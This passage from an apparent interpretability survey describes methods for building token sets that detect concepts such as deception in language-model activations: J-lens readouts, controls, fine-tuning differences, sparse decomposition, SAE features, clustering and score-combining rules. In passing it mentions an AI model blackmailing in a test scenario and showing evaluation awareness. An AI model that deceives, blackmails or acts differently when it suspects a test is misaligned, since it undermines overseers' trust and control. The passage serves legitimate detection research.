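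Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of top-ranked tokens they used, $k$. They used the top 20 to collect the evaluation-awareness tokens, the top 10 to count words from a fixed deception list, and the top 25 to look for "reward" and "bias". A small $k$ keeps out noise and gives a list short enough to read through, but a large $k$ is better for diffuse concepts, whose tokens may each rank fairly low. A large $k$ also seems preferable for collecting candidates, because later steps can remove bad tokens but can't bring back missing ones.

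The number of readouts matters as much as $k$. If readouts were random draws from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a given token would reach the top 20 in one readout out of 7,500. A 200-token prompt read at 40 layers gives 8,000 readouts, so the token would have about a two in three chance of appearing in at least one of them. Neighbouring readouts resemble each other, so the real rate is lower for most tokens, but higher for the few that appear in almost every transcript. A token's appearance somewhere in a transcript is therefore weak evidence without a count of how often it appears on control prompts.

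Another method, which needs no cutoff, ranks tokens by their average score on the prompts with the concept minus their average score on the matched controls. In the earlier example of a concept spread over 25 orthogonal tokens, each token scored 2 standard deviations above the noise. With 20 pairs of prompts, the noise in the average difference falls to $\sqrt{2/20} \approx 0.32$ standard deviations, which puts each of the 25 tokens about 6 standard errors above zero. The highest of 150,000 unrelated tokens would reach about 4.4 by chance, so nearly all of the 25 would rank at the top. This assumes that the concept is equally strong in every prompt and that the pairs differ in nothing else. If the deceptive prompts also mention money more often, words for money will rank higher too.

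The workspace layers are the natural choice for reading out candidate tokens, but their readouts can be combined in several ways. Taking a token's best rank at any of these layers catches concepts that appear only briefly. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, "21" reached the top of the readout first and "42" about 8 percent of the model's depth later, while the answer reached the top only in the final layers. A token's median rank across the workspace layers could miss such a step, but it is much less sensitive to a chance high rank at one layer. The median also suits a state that lasts, such as an intention that the model keeps through a reply.

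Reading every token position requires no guess about where the concept will appear, but produces the most chance hits. Reading one fixed position, such as the start of the reply, makes prompts easy to compare and can catch a persistent disposition, but it will miss a decision the model makes halfway through a task. In those cases, marking the sentence where the behaviour begins and reading the tokens around it makes more sense. The model's reaction may also come early, as it did with the Tylenol overdose.

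Either a person or a language model can judge which tokens are relevant to a concept. The person who defined the concept knows best what it should cover, but may be biased by what they hope to find. A language model can judge thousands of tokens and repeat the task with the order shuffled, though it may accept anything loosely related. Gurnee and colleagues kept only tokens that unambiguously indicated an artificial scenario. Such a strict rule gives a clean set but excludes ambiguous words that may carry part of the concept. A statistical rule would keep any token that separates the concept prompts from the controls, including ones like "contestant" that a judge would reject. Whoever judges should probably see the tokens from both groups mixed together and unlabeled.

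### Removing echoes of the text

Many of the collected tokens will repeat words from the prompt. These can be filtered out by discarding any token that occurs in the text, along with its inflections and fragments. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar check when they had Sonnet 4.5 play characters other than Claude. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the readouts at the start of the model's turn. "Disclaimer" appeared in none of the transcripts and "fiction" only rarely, so the readouts were not just copies of words in the text.

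When a token occurs in a prompt, it is better to ignore it in that prompt's readout than to delete it from the candidate list. If a user asks about fake invoices, for example, "fake" in the readout is uninformative, but it may still be a good candidate on a prompt that doesn't contain the word.

Matching strings doesn't remove words that the text merely suggests, such as "money" in a story about a bank. Controls are more useful for this. In the experiment with "BUT", the words "false", "despite" and "although" were also common when the model's reply started with the option it had rejected. But they were common in both controls too, where the reply started with a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, or with an obviously wrong claim about someone else's preferences. "BUT" was much stronger when the reply started with the rejected option than in either control, so it is a candidate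 for "this goes against my own preference", while the others seem to occur with objections in general.

### Expected words and lucky words

A word list can still miss forms of deception that its author didn't expect. If every token on the list is a synonym for "deceive", it can detect deception only in the form the author imagined, and it is easy to misread a low score as honesty.

A readout can reveal words that a list written in advance would probably leave out, such as "damn". In one experiment, the model had to copy a sentence without thinking about a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concept nearly always appeared in the readout anyway. "Damn" also reached the top five at some point in the copied sentence in 82 percent of trials, compared with 30 percent for the base model (the model before it was trained to act as an assistant). It never appeared when the instruction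 was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret "damn" as a reaction to failing, but note that it may be a response to the instruction itself.

The opposite error is a list that fits only the prompts it came from. Suppose 5,000 irrelevant tokens each have a 10 percent chance of appearing on any given prompt, and a researcher keeps every token that appears on at least three of six deceptive prompts and on none of six controls. About 42 of the irrelevant tokens will pass by chance, and some will look meaningful to anyone trying to explain them. If the tokens must then pass the same test on six new deceptive prompts and six new controls, the expected number of irrelevant tokens left falls to 0.4.

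This is why the last step is to check the list on prompts that were not used to collect it. The new prompts should also differ in subject, because a seventh version of a blackmail story would still share the executive, affair and impending shutdown of the first six. A list collected from deceptive coding sessions should be tested on deceptive medical advice, with honest medical advice as a control. In the main blackmail experiment, Gurnee and colleagues collected evaluation-awareness tokens from six prompts and then measured the effect of ablating them on the same six. This can show that the tokens matter in that scenario, but not that they form a general list for evaluation awareness.

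It helps to record the result for each token separately, since a list can pass because of one word, such as "fake", while the others contribute nothing.

### An open search on Qwen3.6-27B

Researchers tested how much a search could find without a starting word list, using Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers. They looked for "meta-tokens", tokens in a J-lens readout that give non-obvious evidence of the kind of processing the model is doing. They took 500 to 1,000 samples from each of a wide range of datasets, including web text in six languages, factual questions, school mathematics, legal cases, everyday dialogue and coding sessions. A token "fired" on a sample if it reached the top 20 in the readout at any position in roughly layers 20 to 62. A language model then used the firing statistics to propose candidates, each with a guess about the computation it indicated.

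Four filters reduced the candidates:

- **Prevalence.** The token had to fire on many samples.
- **Position.** The search concentrated on punctuation, line breaks and the markers that open a turn in a chat, where many of the interesting tokens appeared.
- **Obviousness.** A probe tried to predict the token from surface features, such as the words it shares with the context. Predictable tokens dropped out.
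- **Relatedness.** A language model rated how closely the token's meaning matched the text, and the researchers kept those with no apparent connection.

People then inspected the remaining candidates. Most of the frequent ones were predictable from the text, and only a handful passed all the filters. The researchers were disappointed, and they blame the J-lens's restriction to single tokens. They suspect that there are similar concepts with no token in Qwen's vocabulary. Many of their finds were Chinese tokens, which fits this explanation because a single Chinese token can represent a whole phrase.

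That may well be right, but the search can't rule out other explanations. The researchers built their lens from only 25 sequences, and they report that meta-tokens are more prevalent in readouts from the official lens for the same model. The filters also suit some concepts better than others. A model rarely deceives anyone when solving school mathematics problems, so a prevalence filter would remove deception words even if the model had perfect tokens for deception. The relatedness filter would remove "fake" from any transcript about fraud. So the small yield is a poor guide to what a search with deceptive prompts and matched controls would find.

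The researchers intervened on a few of the tokens, and the results varied. Four Chinese tokens, with meanings such as "what does this mean" and "this sentence", appeared on ambiguous text, including puns and unmarked lines of poetry. They mostly disappeared when the prompt began with "A poem:". Subtracting their J-lens vectors made the model less likely to recognise puns, rhymes and hints at wordplay. Given the sentence "a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unsteered model explained the pun, while the steered model listed the health benefits of eggs. Subtracting a random vector had little or no effect, even when the researchers looked for the highest steering strength that left the model coherent.

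Ablating the same vectors generally had no effect. The researchers attribute this to the imprecision of the J-lens vectors, and Nanda expected this pattern. Still, success with strong steering alone is weaker evidence that the model relies on these tokens' directions than a successful ablation would have been.

A token meaning "most likely" appeared before the model hedged. On five open-ended questions, the unsteered model committed to a single answer less than 12 percent of the time, and steering against the token significantly increased that rate. For example, when asked where John went after he ran out of pencils, the steered model said he went to the stationery store.

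A candidate token that fails an intervention may still belong in a set used only for detection. The token "gcd" (greatest common divisor) fired on every question the researchers tried about the least common multiple of two numbers, which can be found by dividing their product by their greatest common divisor. The J-lens vector for "gcd" had no causal effect. The researchers then derived new directions from the model's average activations on problems with a particular divisor, and swapped the direction for 9 with the one for 3. For 27 and 90, the model's answer changed from 270 to 810, which is what the formula gives with a divisor of 3. This suggests that "gcd" was a good clue to the calculation, despite the failed intervention on its own vector.

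### Comparing two versions of a model

Candidates can also come from comparing a model before and after some training. If the training introduced the behaviour, tokens that appear only afterwards are worth testing. The simplest way to compare the two versions is to take readouts from both on the same text. Gurnee and colleagues did this with Sonnet 4.5 and its base model. On the transcripts where the model played other characters, "disclaimer" and "fictional" never ranked high in the base model.

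*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) compares the activations themselves. The researchers gave the original and the fine-tuned model the same 10,000 pieces of text, unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer they subtracted one model's activation from the other's and averaged the result at each of the first five token positions:

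$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h^{\text{ft}}_{j}(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_{j}(x_i)\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th text, $j$ is the position and $N$ is the number of texts. Whatever both models compute in common from a text cancels out, and averaging over the texts leaves the constant shift that fine-tuning added.

To turn this difference into tokens, they used the logit lens and, with better results, Patchscope, a method that inserts a vector into a prompt and has the model put it into words. The prompt shows a few words, each followed by itself ("man" leads to "man", "hello" to "hello"), and ends with a question mark. The scaled difference replaces the activation at the question mark, and the model's predictions for the next token form the list. Because the example words affect the result, they used three sets of examples and kept only tokens that ranked in the top 16,384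 for all three. A language model chose, from 30 scales, the one that gave the largest set of tokens with related meanings. Choosing the scale this way probably favours topics with many synonyms over concepts whose tokens look unrelated.

GPT-5 mini then judged the top 20 tokens, using a description of the fine-tuning objective and a list of the 100 most frequent tokens in the training data, excluding common English words. A token counted as relevant only if the judge accepted it in three runs with the order shuffled. Across 33 fine-tuned models, an average of 20 to 80 percent of the tokens at the best position were relevant, depending on the model and the kind of fine-tuning. The average activation of either model alone gave far fewer relevant tokens.

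The percentage of tokens accepted depends somewhat on the judge. When Minder and colleagues repeated the grading with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini accepted the most tokens and Haiku the fewest. Agreement among the three was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The activation difference scored well ahead with every judge, so its lead is more reliable than the exact percentages.

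For abstract concepts, a bigger problem is that the tokens mostly describe the subject of the training data. One model had learned to give risky financial advice, which also made it misbehave more generally. Its list contained "stocks", "options", "investments" and "high", which describe the topic, but no word for harm or bad faith. An AI agent that saw such lists and text from steered models, but could not question the models, recognised misaligned training data or odd behaviour in only three of six cases of this kind. Across all 33 models, an agent that had the same material and could ask five questions identified the broad objective 91 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for an agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the differences.

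The traces also seem to depend on how narrow the training is. Minder and colleagues attribute them to overfitting, since a model trained only on texts about cakes can reduce its errors by representing cakes all the time. Adding one unrelated text for every ten in the training data weakened the traces considerably, and when the amounts were equal, no agent did better on average than recognising the general topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The main exception was one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the judge accepted seven Chinese tokens with meanings such as "on this basis" and "under the condition". Their relevance is hard to judge from only a generic description of chat training. A deceptive tendency acquired in broad training would probably leave weaker traces than these fine-tuned models suggest. Comparing the two versions of the model would also require prompts on which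 they behave differently.

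## Grouping tokens by the model's own structure

With word lists and readouts, a person or a judge model decides that "fake" and "fraud" belong together. Four other methods take the grouping from the model's activations or weights, though someone still has to work out what each group means. Three of these methods group words that the model is disposed to output, and the fourth groups words that it has just processed.

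### Decomposing an activation into a few tokens

A J-lens readout scores every token separately, so tokens with similar vectors, perhaps "fake", "fraud" and "sham", tend to score high together. Sparse decomposition fits the tokens jointly. Given an activation $h$, it looks for at most $k$ J-lens vectors whose weighted sum comes as close to $h$ as possible, with no negative weights:

$$\min_{c}\;\Big\|h-\sum_w c_w\,v_{\ell,w}\Big\|^2 \quad\text{where } c_w\ge 0 \text{ and at most } k \text{ weights exceed } 0$$

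The output is a list of up to $k$ tokens with a weight for each. There are about $10^{104}$ ways to choose 25 vectors from a vocabulary of 150,000, which is too many to try. Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm that builds the list one token at a time. In its usual form, it picks the vector with the largest inner product with the activation, gives it a weight, and subtracts the weighted vector from the activation. It then picks the vector that best matches the remainder and adjusts the weights of all the chosen vectors with a gradient step that reduces the error. If negative weights are not allowed, it sets any weight that falls below zero to zero. It stops after choosing $k$ vectors.

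A two-dimensional example with invented coordinates shows how this differs from a readout. Three tokens have vectors of length 1: "fake" is (1, 0), "fraud" is (0.8, 0.6) and "money" is (0, 1). The activation is (8, 7). Its inner products are 10.6 with "fraud", 8 with "fake" and 7 with "money", so a readout of the top two tokens contains "fraud" and "fake". But no sum of those two vectors with non-negative weights equals (8, 7). The closest is 10.6 times "fraud" alone, which is 0.8 away from the activation.

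Gradient pursuit also starts with "fraud". That leaves (−0.48, 0.64), which points towards "money" and away from "fake", so "money" comes next. Once the weights have settled, the sum is exact. It is not the only exact answer, though:

$$\begin{pmatrix}8\\7\end{pmatrix} = 10\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.6\end{pmatrix}+1\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = 8\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+7\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

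The same activation can be written as ten parts "fraud" plus one part "money", or as eight parts "fake" plus seven parts "money". The largest component of the second decomposition, "fake", is absent from the first. Both use two vectors and no negative weights, and the algorithm returns the first only because it starts with the vector that fits best on its own.

Such exact ties are less likely in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the usual mathematical guarantee against them doesn't help much here. An exact decomposition into $k$ vectors is guaranteed to be the only one with $k$ or fewer vectors if the cosine between any two vectors in the dictionary is below $1/(2k-1)$. For 25 vectors that limit is about 0.02, and the J-lens vectors of related words presumably overlap far more. The guarantee also covers only exact decompositions, while real ones leave most of the activation unexplained,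 so many different selections may fit almost equally well. The formal definition of the J-space in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* allows for this by treating two collections of vectors as close if they reconstruct the model's activations about equally well, even if they share no vectors.

The result also depends on $k$. To see how many vectors an activation supports, Gurnee and colleagues kept adding J-lens vectors and compared each improvement with what random directions would give. J-lens vectors stopped outperforming random directions at close to zero vectors in the first third of the layers, and at around 25 at a typical position in the workspace layers. This number varies with the context, so a fixed limit of 25 will include some noise at positions that support fewer vectors.

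Sparse decomposition is better at listing separate concepts than at collecting all the words for one. Its lists are typically less redundant than the top of a readout, because once the sum includes "fraud", adding "fake" improves the approximation only slightly. The list therefore tends to include only one or two of a group of synonyms, and which ones it includes may change from one activation to the next. It also mixes tokens from all the concepts active at that position, without showing which tokens belong together.

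There are two ways to recover the missing members. One is to delete a chosen token from the dictionary and run the decomposition again. In the example, deleting "fraud" brings in "fake", which suggests the two are near-substitutes. The other is to decompose many activations and find which tokens appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. This method finds words that occur side by side, such as "leverage" and "threat", but it can make synonyms look unrelated, because a decomposition that selects one tends to leave out the other.

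A researcher can also decompose a vector that already isolates one concept. Gurnee and colleagues did this with the general-purpose concept vectors described earlier, subtracting the average over 100 other concepts and decomposing the rest with $k=16$. All the resulting tokens should relate to the same concept, though they account for only a small part of the vector. However, someone has to name the concept in the prompt that produces the vector.

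### Projecting learned directions onto the vocabulary

Some directions are already separate in a trained model, and each can have its own list of tokens. In 2022 Mor Geva and colleagues made such lists for MLP layers. The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, which they called value vectors. They multiplied these by the unembedding matrix to score each token, and found that the highest-scoring tokens for many of the vectors share a theme.

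SAE features can be turned into token sets the same way, and they come in much larger dictionaries. Each feature has a direction $d$, the vector that the autoencoder adds when the feature is active. Multiplying $d$ by the J-lens matrix and then by the unembedding matrix gives every token a score, $s = W_U J_\ell\, d$, and the highest-scoring tokens form the set. Because the direction is fixed, the set doesn't depend on the text the model is reading.

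A ranking always has a top, even when the direction has nothing to do with any word. To separate the meaningful lists from the rest, Gurnee and colleagues use lens kurtosis, which measures how far the scores depart from a bell curve by having a few extreme values:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{w}\left(\frac{s_w-\bar s}{\sigma}\right)^4-3$$

Here $N$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\bar s$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Normally distributed scores give a $\kappa$ of 0. Because of the fourth power, a few tokens that score far above the others can raise $\kappa$ a lot. The feature for numerical constraints, whose top tokens are spellings of "limit", has a $\kappa$ of 20.9. A feature for the loop variable in a countdown loop and one for section headings in academic papers both have a $\kappa$ of 0.3, and their top tokens are unrelated to the texts that activate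 them.

A high $\kappa$ alone doesn't show that a feature stands for an abstract concept, because features that produce the next word also have a high $\kappa$. Gurnee and colleagues count a feature as an output feature if, in the texts that activate it most, the actual next token is among the feature's ten highest-scoring tokens more than 10 percent of the time. After they exclude these features, the share of features above the kurtosis threshold starts to rise where the workspace layers begin and reaches the peak of about 15 percent mentioned earlier.

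There is some evidence that features with a high $\kappa$ lie closer to the directions the model uses than single tokens do. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next MLP layer amplifies a direction compared with a random one. For J-lens vectors, this ratio rises to about 10 in the workspace layers, and in the early part of that band it is even higher for the one percent of features with the highest $\kappa$. They suggest that these features may match the model's own representations better because they don't have to correspond to one token. If so, a good feature's direction could be more useful for detection than any word on its list.

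However, the kurtosis test is biased against diffuse concepts, which are the hardest to find by other means. In the simplified model from the section on diffuse concepts, a concept's direction is an even sum of the directions of $m$ tokens. If all other tokens are unrelated to that direction, then with 5,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 150,000, the direction of a single token has a $\kappa$ of about 156. An even sum of 25 tokens has a $\kappa$ of about 6 if the tokens are orthogonal, and about 275 if any two have a cosine of 0.3. Real values are much lower (20.9 is in the top 0.1 percent), but the order should hold. A threshold on $\kappa$ will therefore keep families of synonyms and may discard a feature whose tokens are as varied as "hiding", "manipulation" and "unsafe". A low $\kappa$ shows that the top tokens describe a feature badly, but the feature may still be meaningful.

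The other common failure comes from the autoencoder, which can merge things that the model represents separately into one feature. Gurnee and colleagues warn that some features may mix content from inside and outside the J-space. Comparing a feature's top tokens with the texts that activate it most can help detect this. If the tokens are about fraud but the texts are about accounting in general, the token list describes the feature too narrowly.

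### Clustering activations

The methods above treat a concept as a direction. If the activations for a concept form a curved shape instead, no single direction will capture it, but the activations may still lie close together, in groups that clustering can find. In 2022 Fahim Dalvi and colleagues clustered the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, and had people label the clusters. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) applied a newer version of this approach to nine models from the GPT-2, Llama, Qwen3 and Tulu 3 families, mainly to compare layers and models.

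The main English analysis ran 5,000 Wikipedia sentences through each model and kept the activations at 100,000 token positions. At each layer, the activations were rescaled to the same length and compressed to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points close together. The HDBSCAN algorithm then grouped dense regions into clusters of at least 50 positions and left isolated points unassigned. A language model wrote a short label for each cluster from up to 20 of the cluster's most frequent tokens, ten common predictions for the next token and four example contexts.

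This produced 9,398 labelled clusters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 11,496 for Qwen3-8B, or roughly 300 per layer. Across all models and layers, a median of 45 percent of positions belonged to a cluster. The labels from the Llama family include "month names", "cricket terminology" and "prepositions and conjunctions". In Llama, 45.7 percent of clusters were based on meaning and 45.1 percent on grammar or form, compared with 39.8 and 53.2 percent in Qwen. Purely grammatical clusters became less common in later layers, where more clusters combined form and meaning.

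Almost all the clusters reflect what the model has read. The labelling model judged that the current token and its context best explained 93 percent of clusters in Llama and 96 percent in Qwen. For the rest, it judged that the predicted next tokens also supported the interpretation, and it found no cluster that the predictions alone explained best. The instructions probably contributed to this result by describing the predicted tokens as "auxiliary evidence", but the gap is too wide for the wording alone to explain.

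A likelier explanation is that Specht and colleagues cluster by the distances between whole activations. In Claude, J-lens vectors account for only a small part of an activation's variance. If the same is true in Llama and Qwen, two activations can carry the same concept in the J-space but be far apart because of grammar, position and formatting. The concept would then have little influence on the clusters. Clustering only the J-space part of each activation might give groups that are closer to what the model could output, although sparse decomposition does not determine that part uniquely.

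The clusters also group translations together only to a limited extent. Specht and colleagues clustered English and Mandarin text jointly, then measured how much a sentence's cluster membership overlapped with its translation's. For Qwen3-4B the overlap was 0.245, compared with 0.196 for randomly paired sentences. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was 0.176, compared with 0.152, and for GPT-2 there was practically no difference. A token set taken from one of these clusters could easily contain the English words for a concept and miss the Chinese ones, even though both can appear together in a J-lens readout.

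For deception, the choice of text is probably the biggest obstacle. A concept needs 50 positions out of 100,000 to form a cluster, and Wikipedia articles are seldom deceptive. They do describe frauds and hoaxes, so deception words could form a cluster, but it would contain positions where the model processes text about deception. Detecting the model's own deception would require activations from transcripts in which it deceives. Those transcripts would have to make up a substantial part of the sample, because HDBSCAN's computing requirements limit the method to around 100,000 positions.

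Comparing clusters from two versions of a model could in principle show what training has added. Specht and colleagues matched clusters between successive training stages of Tulu 3 and left a cluster unmatched if pairing it would give a difference score above 0.0025. The score compares two clusters over all pairs of positions, and a rare cluster contains almost none of those pairs. If membership is all or nothing, two clusters of 50 positions each have a score of only about 0.001 even when they share no positions, so they could be matched. This may be why one of the best-scoring matches at layer 15 pairs "name beginnings" with "equality symbols". A small new cluster for some form of deception could be missed because it was falsely matched in the same way.

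### Training a model with named concepts

Developers can build concepts into a model instead of searching for them in a finished one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model in which more than 33,000 concepts each have their own label and vector. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens.

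To make the list of concepts, the researchers extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into a library. They then trained an annotator to mark which concepts occur in each short chunk of the training text. In the model itself, a concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer and rebuilds the final state as a sum:

$$\bar h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

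The $K_i$ are the vectors of the named concepts, and the $k_i$ indicate how active they are. The $U_j$ are the vectors of unnamed concepts, which the model learns for whatever the library doesn't cover. There are three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. The remainder is $\varepsilon$. Since the output layer is linear, the score of any token $y$ is exactly a sum of contributions. Named concept $i$ contributes $k_i K_i^\top W_y$, where $W_y$ is the row of the output matrix for that token.

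The token set for a named concept $c$ consists of the tokens with the highest scores in $W K_c$, the product of the output matrix and the concept's vector. To test whether these tokens fit the concept, Madsen and colleagues gave a language model the label, description and top tokens for each concept in a random sample, and it rated each match from 1 (no relationship) to 5 (the tokens unambiguously represent the concept). Steerling-8B's average rating was 3.77, close to the 3.87 they had extrapolated from smaller models.

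The training objective rewards detecting which concepts occur in a chunk and predicting the masked tokens, but nothing in it directly rewards matching a concept's vector to particular words. The match improved mainly with the amount of training text. How far it could improve is unclear, because a curve fitted to computing power alone levels off at 3.92, while one fitted to model size and training text together approaches the maximum of 5.

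An average of 3.77 suggests that most lists have a recognisable connection to their labels, but it doesn't show whether the weak lists are spread evenly or concentrated among abstract concepts. The judge also sees the label and only has to decide whether the tokens fit, which is easier than a researcher's task of interpreting an unlabelled list. Guessing the label from the tokens would be a harder test and closer to how people use readouts.

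A steering test on a late checkpoint from the main training run gives some evidence that the vectors affect the output as intended. A judge scored how strongly each of 72 random concepts appeared in the generated text, from 0 to 2. The average was 1.07 when the concept's vector was added, 0.91 when the label and description were put in the prompt, and 0.03 with neither. But adding the vector lowered text quality from 1.11 to 0.97 on the same scale, while prompting raised it to 1.59. For about a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, the concept module never registered the concept at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the lack of steering during the main training run, and they added a steering phase to the next stage.

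Subtracting a concept's vector lowers the scores of the tokens at the top of its list and raises those at the bottom, which may have no meaningful relation to the concept. When the researchers subtracted the vector for academic and commercial publishing, it promoted "problem" and "breakpoints". They solved this by lowering only the scores of tokens with a positive value. The same problem can occur with any direction projected onto the vocabulary, so a token's negative score for a concept shouldn't count as evidence of the concept's opposite.

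The reliability of a named concept also depends on its annotations, which record what a passage contains. A concept labelled "deception" would therefore be active in text about lies and scams, but it might not be active when the model writes a calm, plausible and false report in which no word suggests deception. The label can also become less accurate during training, because the model can start to use the concept's activation to carry other information that helps it predict tokens. This problem is known as concept leakage. Replacing the model's own concept activations with the annotated ones in part of the training limits it.

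### Which method could find deception unprompted

The four methods differ in whose words end up in a group and in what determines that the group exists:

| Method | Input | Words in a group | What defines a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse decomposition | One activation or direction | Words the model is disposed to say | Joint fit to that input, with all active concepts mixed together |
| Projected SAE features | A dictionary of learned directions | Words the model is disposed to say | The training of the autoencoder, without labels |
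| Activation clusters | Activations from a sample of text | Words the model has just read | Dense regions of activations |
| Named concept vectors | A model trained on annotated text | Words the vector makes more likely | A library that its builders compile in advance |

Words the model is disposed to say are more relevant to detecting deception than words it has read, which is a weakness of clustering in its present form. Named vectors can return a set for deception only if the library includes that concept. A model could instead learn deception as one of its unnamed vectors, but someone would then have to identify the vector from its tokens, as with an SAE feature. Sparse decomposition needs no label and can find deception words in any activation where they are strong enough, but the researcher has to group them.

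Projected SAE features come closest to finding token sets without the researcher choosing a concept first, because the autoencoder learns its features without being told what to look for and each feature has its own token list. But the right list is hard to identify, since fifteen percent of a million features is 150,000 lists. A search for "deceive" would find lists of synonyms and miss more varied ones, if the kurtosis threshold hasn't already removed them. Selecting features by when they activate is probably more effective. For instance, a researcher could rank them by how much more active they are in deceptive transcripts than in matched honest ones, and use the tokens only to describe the selected features. The researcher would still be directing the search, but with examples of the behaviour instead of a list of words.

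## Combining a token set into one score or direction

Each token in a set gets its own score at every layer and position. To compare two transcripts or set off an alarm, a researcher needs to combine these scores into a single number, the set score. There are several ways to do this, and a rule that works well for a concept spread across many tokens can miss a concept that a single word names.

### Six rules

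Let $S$ be a set of $m$ tokens, and $p_w$ the probability that the lens gives token $w$ for an activation $h$. The main options are:

- **Count in the top $k$.** The number of members that rank $k$ or better in the readout.
- **Best rank.** The rank of the highest member, $\min_{w\in S}\text{rank}(w)$.
- **Summed probability.** $\sum_{w\in S}p_w$.
- **Mean minus controls.** The average log-probability of the members minus the average for a set $C$ of $n$ unrelated words:

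$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{w\in S}\log p_w-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c\in C}\log p_c$$

- **Weighted sum.** $b+\sum_{w\in S}a_w\log p_w$, with the weights $a_w$ and the constant $b$ fitted to labelled examples.
- **Projection.** The share of the activation that lies in the subspace spanned by the members' J-lens vectors. With those vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, this is $\|VV^\dagger h\|^2/\|h\|^2$.

An invented example shows how much the choice of combining method matters. Suppose a set has three tokens, with log-probabilities of −6, −7 and −8 at position A and −2, −12 and −12 at position B. The control words average −12 at both positions.

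| Rule | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Members in the top 10 | possibly 0 | 1 |
| Summed probability | 0.004 | 0.135 |
| Mean minus controls | 5 | 3.3 |
| Median minus controls | 5 | 0 |

A log-probability of −2 is a probability of 0.135. At most seven tokens can have a probability that high, so the word must be in the top ten at B. At A, the best member has a probability of only 0.0025, and dozens of other tokens could rank above it. Counting and summing therefore give a higher score to B, where one word stands out, while the mean gives a higher score to A, where all three words are moderately raised.

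The simplified model from the section on diffuse concepts allows a more general comparison. Take 25 tokens with orthogonal directions, and a concept at 4 times the strength of the noise. Set each rule's threshold so that it gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time. The rules then detect the concept at these rates:

| Rule | Concept spread evenly over all 25 tokens | Over 5 of them | On one token |
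|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 95% | 30% | 6% |
| Highest single score | 13% | 27% | 74% |
| Projection | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Taking the mean is clearly best for a diffuse concept, and using only the best member is clearly best for a concept with its own word. Projection is a compromise when we don't know how the concept is spread, but it ignores signs, so an activation that points away from every member counts as much as one that points towards them. The projection score also grows with the size of the set. If activations were random, 28 vectors in a space of 5,000 dimensions would capture about 0.6 percent of the variance by chance, so the fair comparison is with random sets of the same size.

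Summed probability mostly behaves like the best-member rule, because the largest probability is usually much larger than the rest. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a strong unrelated concept lowers the probabilities of all the members. Subtracting the controls removes this effect, because their probabilities fall by the same factor as the members'.

The controls don't correct for differences between tokens. A common word like "test" may score fairly high on almost any text, while a rare one may never do so. One remedy is to measure the average and standard deviation of each token's score on ordinary text, then convert each score to standard deviations above that token's average before combining them.

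### The direction behind a score

The mean-minus-controls rule looks like a calculation on probabilities, but it amounts to measuring the activation along one direction. Softmax subtracts the same constant from every token's log-probability, and the constant cancels in the difference. What remains at one layer is

$$\frac{\langle h,d\rangle}{r(h)},\qquad d=\frac1m\sum_{w\in S}v_w-\frac1n\sum_{c\in C}v_c$$

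where $v_w$ is the J-lens vector of token $w$ and $r(h)$ is the number by which the normalisation step divides. One inner product per layer is therefore enough for the whole set, and $d$ can also serve for steering. Tokens with longer vectors count for more in $d$, unless the researcher first scales them all to the same length.

Ablating the set's average direction $d$, however, removes only one dimension. If the set has 25 orthogonal vectors of equal length and the activation contains only the vector for "fake", removing $d$ takes out 4 percent of the "fake" component. To suppress whichever members are active, a researcher has to remove the whole subspace that the set spans.

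### Correlated members and fitted weights

Weights can stop spelling variants from counting several times over. Suppose a set has four spellings of one word, whose noise has a correlation of 0.9, and a fifth word with independent noise. The concept raises each score by 2 standard deviations. The equal-weight mean has a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.5. The best possible weights are

$$a\propto\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

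where $\mu$ holds the amount by which the concept raises each score and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise. They give each spelling about a quarter of the fifth word's weight and raise the ratio to 2.9. Averaging the four spellings first, and then averaging the result with the fifth word, does practically as well and needs no labelled data. (Averaging the fragments of a split word still doesn't help.)

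Adding tokens to a set can also make its score worse. With equal weights and independent noise, a new token improves the signal-to-noise ratio only if its signal is more than about half the average signal of the existing tokens. Two strong words can therefore give a better score than the same two words combined with 26 weak ones.

In principle, fitting a weight for each token gives weak members of the set little influence, and a negative weight can make an ambiguous word count against the concept. But fitting requires labelled examples of the model actually deceiving someone, which are scarce. With 28 weights and a few dozen transcripts, the fitted score can easily track the subject matter of the deceptive transcripts instead of deception.

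### Groups of answer words

In *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories* (March 2026, not peer reviewed), Lee and Yoshinaga combine both steps by averaging within groups of variants and fitting a classifier to the groups. They tried to detect when a model is wrong about a fact. Six open models had to judge 6,084 true and false statements in six domains, such as cities and scientific facts, answering each with one word, "True" or "False".

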